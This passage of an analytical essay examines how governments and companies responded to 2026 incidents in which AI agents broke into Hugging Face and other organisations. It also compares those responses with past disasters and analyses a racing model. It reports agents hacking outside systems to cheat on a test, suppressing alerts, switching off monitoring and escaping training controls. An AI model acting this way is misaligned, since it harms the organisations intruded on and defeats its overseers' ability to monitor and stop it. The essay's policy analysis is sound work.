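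Outsiders can establish much less without the developer's records. In its work in Canada, Transluce could describe and date the attempts, but could say only that they were consistent with OpenAI's agents. Bonta has legal powers that Transluce lacks, but his figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and he says in his complaint that the full extent of the problem remains unknown.

### The three questions

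Outsiders could see the attack on Hugging Face and understand, without any knowledge of computing, that AI agents had broken into a company to cheat on a test. But the victim was itself an AI company and could search thousands of log entries with its own AI tools. It had first tried commercial models, which refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. A small business or a hospital might have noticed less, or mistaken the intruder for an ordinary criminal.

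OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion within days, but the cause is still in dispute five months later. By contrast, scientists needed 34 months to trace the ozone hole to chlorine, but once they had, everyone knew which companies made CFCs. The quick admission in the Hugging Face case depended on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. Google confirmed its cases only after a newspaper asked.

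On the third question, there was still time to act. The agents did no lasting damage, and OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major one but added that it "might be the last one we get". Carlsmith's argument that more capable systems will hide their misbehaviour better is one reason to take that possibility seriously. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

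How much time remains also depends on how quickly a developer can stop an agent after noticing that it has escaped. In July OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done. On 20 September, according to the complaint, it detected another escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in.

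## Whether the 2026 intrusions tightened control of AI

In the five months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, developers paused some of their work, six technology executives signed an accord at the White House, nine governments signed a declaration in Paris, and California sued OpenAI. Of these, only the lawsuit could force a developer to do anything.

### What changed after July 2026

The last column of the table is a judgement, based on timing and on the reasons people gave.

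| Response | Date | Legal force | Did the intrusions cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | August and September | None, company decisions | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 23 September | Would bind if passed | Partly |
| US–China dialogue on AI | 25 September | None, talks only | Possibly |
| White House accord | 29 September | None, voluntary | Partly |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Investigation under existing law | No, it began earlier |
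| Paris Declaration | 9 November | None, voluntary | Probably in part |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Could bind OpenAI | Yes |

The companies acted first. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, Axios reported. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got past OpenAI's controls on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause on most work in which its most capable models used software tools. These pauses delayed the companies' work in a competitive market, but they were voluntary, so each company could decide when to resume.

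Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest response. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies.

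Sanders' office said the intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models made the bill necessary. It also complained that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour earlier promises to pause if AI became hard to control. That was a little unfair to OpenAI after its two-week pause in August, although that pause was very short compared with the one in the bill. The intrusions strengthened an existing case for the bill, since campaigners had wanted to ban superintelligence before July.

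Some current employees of AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times still considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill's sponsors seem to have been planning for a later Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that they wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won back both houses in November.

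President Trump preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), and some commentators call it the "Joint Commitment". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

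Each company promised to monitor its own models, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after quite different tests.

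The intrusions' influence on the accord is clearest in one clause, in which the companies promised to make sure their systems do not unintentionally hack into other systems. The rest covers older concerns, such as biological and chemical threats. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thought the accord was in many ways a positive step but left other questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

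Two other federal actions are harder to attribute to the intrusions. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun its inquiry into AI developers before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The dialogue with China followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and includes a channel for discussing AI incidents. The intrusions may have made that channel seem more urgent, but neither country has agreed to any limits.

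The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is the most detailed international response so far. It never mentions the intrusions, but parts of it are closely relevant to them. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models "including during training and internal use", which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. The signatories also want to share information about serious "AI control incidents" and early signs of harm.

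These promises are weaker than they first appear. The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate". The declaration also builds on work from before July, including safety commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul. Its signatories are nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not among them.

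California's lawsuit is the response with the clearest cause and the most legal force. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News. Neither claim requires a new AI law, so California could act within four months of the attack, but a judge will have to decide whether rules written for other kinds of business apply to an AI company's internal tests. A ruling would directly bind only OpenAI, although other developers would probably take notice.

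### What earlier disasters changed

The outcome so far is less surprising in light of other disasters. The Option Space, a publication on AI geopolitics, examined four cases and concluded that a warning is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions already hold: an institution can convene governments and draft a treaty, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives are aligned, and workable solutions exist.

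The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, met few of these conditions. On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's reactors partly melted down. The accident released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Other governments studied it and improved their own training and emergency plans, but they signed no treaty, because the harm stayed inside the United States and American regulators could fix the faults themselves.

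The American nuclear industry did set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. The institute wrote standards, inspected plants and showed every operator how it compared with the others. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, operators modeled a worldwide association on the institute. The White House accord could conceivably develop similarly, since the AI companies agreed to meet regularly and write standards. But the institute sent inspectors into its members' plants under a common system, and the AI companies have not yet agreed on one.

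Chernobyl produced treaties faster than any of the other cases. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only under pressure from Sweden. Within five months governments had drafted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it.

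The Option Space gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) much of the credit for the post-Chernobyl conventions. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had both nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties. Without it, governments would first have had to agree on who should hold the meeting. The conventions were also easier to accept because they covered only warnings and assistance after an accident, so no government had to close or rebuild a reactor. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

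Covid-19 caused far more harm than any of these accidents, yet the response took longer. Governments agreed in December 2021 to write a pandemic treaty, and adopted one in 2025. It has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not take part. The World Health Organization already existed, but governments disagreed about where the virus came from, and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own people.

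The ozone case fits the five conditions less neatly than The Option Space suggests. The Option Space argues that nearly everything was in place when the hole appeared, including DuPont's profitable substitutes for CFCs. UNEP was already organising negotiations, but in 1987 the main substitutes were still years away and scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole, so two of the five conditions were at best partly met. Governments still agreed to a 50 per cent cut, and by the time they agreed to a phase-out in 1990, both conditions were much closer to being met.

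This suggests that governments and companies can supply the conditions as a crisis unfolds, rather than needing them all in place beforehand. Five conditions drawn from four cases are also easy to fit to the facts afterwards. The Option Space acknowledges that the conditions overlap and calls them "a rough map", which seems about right.

### How AI compares

The 2026 intrusions meet some of these conditions better than The Option Space expected, and others hardly at all.

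| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone, 1987 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | IAEA | UNEP | Evaluation networks, no treaty body |
| Clear cause | Yes | Strongly suspected | Company known, cause disputed |
| Cross-border harm | Severe | Expected everywhere | Slight |
| Aligned politics | Yes, after pressure | Partly | No |
| Solutions | Yes, for notification | Partly | For security, but not for AI's goals |

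AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The Paris signatories mention an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and want to use it to make test results easier to compare. The network could eventually provide the shared evidence that UNEP's panels gave the parties to the Montreal Protocol. But UNEP also had a mandate to negotiate limits by 1987, and the Paris text gives nobody a comparable mandate or deadline.

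The Option Space predicted that people would struggle to tell whether an AI failure came from the model, the way a company used it or a hostile user. Attribution has gone better than that, since OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within days. But people still dispute the cause, and if the agents' goals were partly to blame, no company can yet show that it has a reliable fix.

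The agents' intrusions crossed borders, as the Australian and Canadian cases showed, but they did very little harm, whereas Chernobyl left European governments with contaminated farmland to worry about. Canada signed the Paris Declaration and Australia did not, so being a victim doesn't seem to have determined which governments signed.

Politics is the largest obstacle to tighter control of AI. Common Dreams reports that in September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, speaking of AI, that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in". The Reagan administration was also hostile to regulation, but its economists' estimate of the lives at stake probably helped the supporters of CFC controls win. No one can make a similar calculation for AI yet, because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe or how much a given rule would reduce it.

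### Why fear alone may not slow a race

Suppose a future warning convinced every developer that an AI disaster would be far worse than they had thought. They might still not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why with a model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

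follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe system and π is the chance that the system is safe. D is the loss that each rival suffers if it is not, I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the value. The same term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, because a disaster would hurt the follower just as much as the leader. To find out whether it pays to go first, a developer subtracts the second line from the first:

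leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The cost of disaster no longer appears in the expression. For example, suppose V = 20, π = 0.8 and I = 10, and the leader takes the whole prize, so S = 0. The table shows what happens if a warning raises the estimated cost of disaster from 100 to 200.

| | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −14 | −34 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −40 |
| Advantage of going first | 6 | 6 |

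A developer in this position expects a loss either way, but the expected loss is always 6 smaller if it goes first. It would therefore deploy a system that it expected to do more harm than good, even to itself.

The paper calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a developer does better by going first once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 37.5. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 62.5 and the lower limit stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the range in which developers deploy against their own interests.

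Under nuclear deterrence, a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AI model, waiting protects nobody, because the rival deploys instead and the follower suffers the same disaster.

A warning can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first then becomes

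π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

where π₁ is the developer's estimate of its own chance of success and π₂ its estimate of the rival's. (This again assumes that the leader takes everything.) Suppose a developer puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75. With D at 100, the advantage of going first is 11 instead of 6, and with D at 200 it is 16. At that point the developer would deploy even a worthless system, just to stop the rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one.

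Each rival can believe it is safer than the other, though at most one can be right. The paper cites public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as examples of this reasoning. If those statements are sincere, the people most worried about AI may have the strongest motive to race.

### What the result depends on

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions, the most important being that somebody is about to deploy. A developer in the model compares going first only with letting its rival go first, not with both waiting. In the example, each gets zero if neither deploys, which is much better than losing 14. Each would therefore prefer to wait if it were sure the other was waiting too, and a larger D would strengthen that preference.

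Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached this more hopeful result in *Strategic Preemption* (2025). In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players decide whether to cooperate before the race starts, while the other model begins with the race already under way.

The two models therefore differ mainly on whether rivals can still trust each other to stop. Inspections could help, for example by monitoring the computers used for training, and *Strategic Preemption* accepts that they would let the leader slow down while its rival was far behind. It also warns that inspections could backfire near the end of the race, because a developer that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system first.

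The argument also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. In the example, if the follower could count on 40 per cent of the value, neither rival would deploy before it was worthwhile for both together. With an equal split, neither would gain by going first. Several companies now sell competing AI models, so being ahead has not yet meant winning the whole market. But the assumption is about AGI, and a company or country that expected the winner to take nearly everything there would race now.

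This is probably the main difference from CFCs. Thinner ozone also harmed everyone, including companies and countries that had given up CFCs, so the damage alone gave producers little reason to stop first. But a producer that stopped first could expect to lose some sales for a few years, not its independence. The treaty also imposed trade penalties that, unlike the ozone loss, fell more heavily on countries that stayed out.

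A cost that falls only on the developer responsible does not cancel out. *Strategic Preemption* proposes that developers deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. It calculates that the deposit would have to be twice D to make a developer as careful as someone who weighed the interests of both rivals. Nobody could pay that if D were the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

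The paper may overstate the required deposit. In its text, a developer loses the deposit whether or not anything goes wrong, but in its equation, the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. With D at 100 and a 20 per cent chance of failure, the equation requires a deposit of 200. If the developer were certain to lose the deposit, 40 would be enough.

California's lawsuit is a small example of such a cost, since any penalty would fall on OpenAI and not on its competitors. The embarrassment and lost time that followed the July attack also fell on OpenAI and not on its competitors. This may be why OpenAI paused after an incident that did little damage to the world, although, if the model is right, fear of a far larger disaster would not have slowed it down.

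The paper also assumes that people learn from a warning shot that disasters are worse, when they might learn that disasters are more likely. The probability of success, π, does not cancel out of the calculation. If developers in the original example cut their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which going first is worthwhile rises from 12.5 to 20. That is a real delay, but 20 is still far below the 120 at which deployment would have a positive expected value. The 2026 intrusions were mostly a warning about likelihood, since they caused little damage but showed that agents at leading companies could escape more easily than their developers had thought.

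### The case that rivals can agree

People who are more hopeful about an AI treaty often point to the Montreal Protocol, which The Option Space notes is frequently cited as a model for global cooperation. The comparison has some merit because AI executives, like DuPont in 1986, have reason to prefer rules that also bind their competitors. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times.

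Regulators would also have few companies to oversee. Thirteen signed the White House accord, the Paris Declaration or both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four developers that have admitted their models broke into outside organisations, all signed the White House accord. If a few companies train nearly all of the most capable models, governments do not need to monitor millions of users to control how companies train and test the models.

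But a company's request for rules is weak evidence that it would accept costly ones. DuPont first asked for only a mild limit, and when it later agreed to stop making CFCs, it could sell its customers substitutes. An AI developer that gave up its most capable models would have no obvious replacement to sell.

It also matters who signs. The Montreal Protocol had few signatories at first, but they included the countries that made most of the world's CFCs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based outside the countries that signed in Paris, and none of those countries can speak for China's developers. The companies' presence partly makes up for this, since OpenAI and Anthropic made their own promises.

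The Montreal Protocol also worked because governments could measure what they were limiting. They could cut CFC production by 50 per cent, check the figures, and later raise the cut to 100 per cent. AI has no equally good unit of measurement. A government can count the computer chips a developer uses, but that number is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. The signatories in Paris promised to work on common standards and methods of evaluation, which is closer to the Vienna Convention than to the Montreal Protocol.

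The Sanders and Casar bill is closer to the Montreal Protocol. MeriTalk reports that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. Like Montreal's trade penalties, these controls would put pressure on countries that stayed out of the agreements. An export control on AI chips might be as powerful as those penalties at first, but it would give a rival a strong reason to make its own chips.

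### Five months is early

A fair comparison has to allow for how little time has passed since the 2026 intrusions. In October 1985, five months after Farman's team reported the ozone hole, no government had changed a limit on CFCs because of it. Most people had not heard of the hole, and it would have looked like a failed warning.

By that standard, the response to the AI intrusions has been fast. OpenAI paused some of its training within a month of admitting responsibility, while DuPont took 16 months to ask for a limit on CFCs and 34 months to promise to stop making them. Part of the difference is that OpenAI made a smaller commitment. It intended its pause to be temporary, whereas DuPont was planning to leave the business.

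Chernobyl is a more demanding comparison, because governments drafted two binding conventions within five months of the accident. The five months since the July attack have produced only voluntary promises. The conventions are a reasonable guide to what governments could have agreed on quickly, because a duty to tell other countries about an escaped AI agent would resemble a duty to tell them about a radiation leak, and it would not require anyone to stop building AI. In Paris, nine governments agreed only to consider whether they needed such a mechanism.

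If controls on AI followed the ozone timetable, the first binding limits would come in November 2028, 28 months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a decision to end the most dangerous practices would come in August 2031. AI controls may take longer, because governments were already negotiating over ozone in 1985. On some extrapolations, AI would be carrying out months-long research projects before the first limits took effect.
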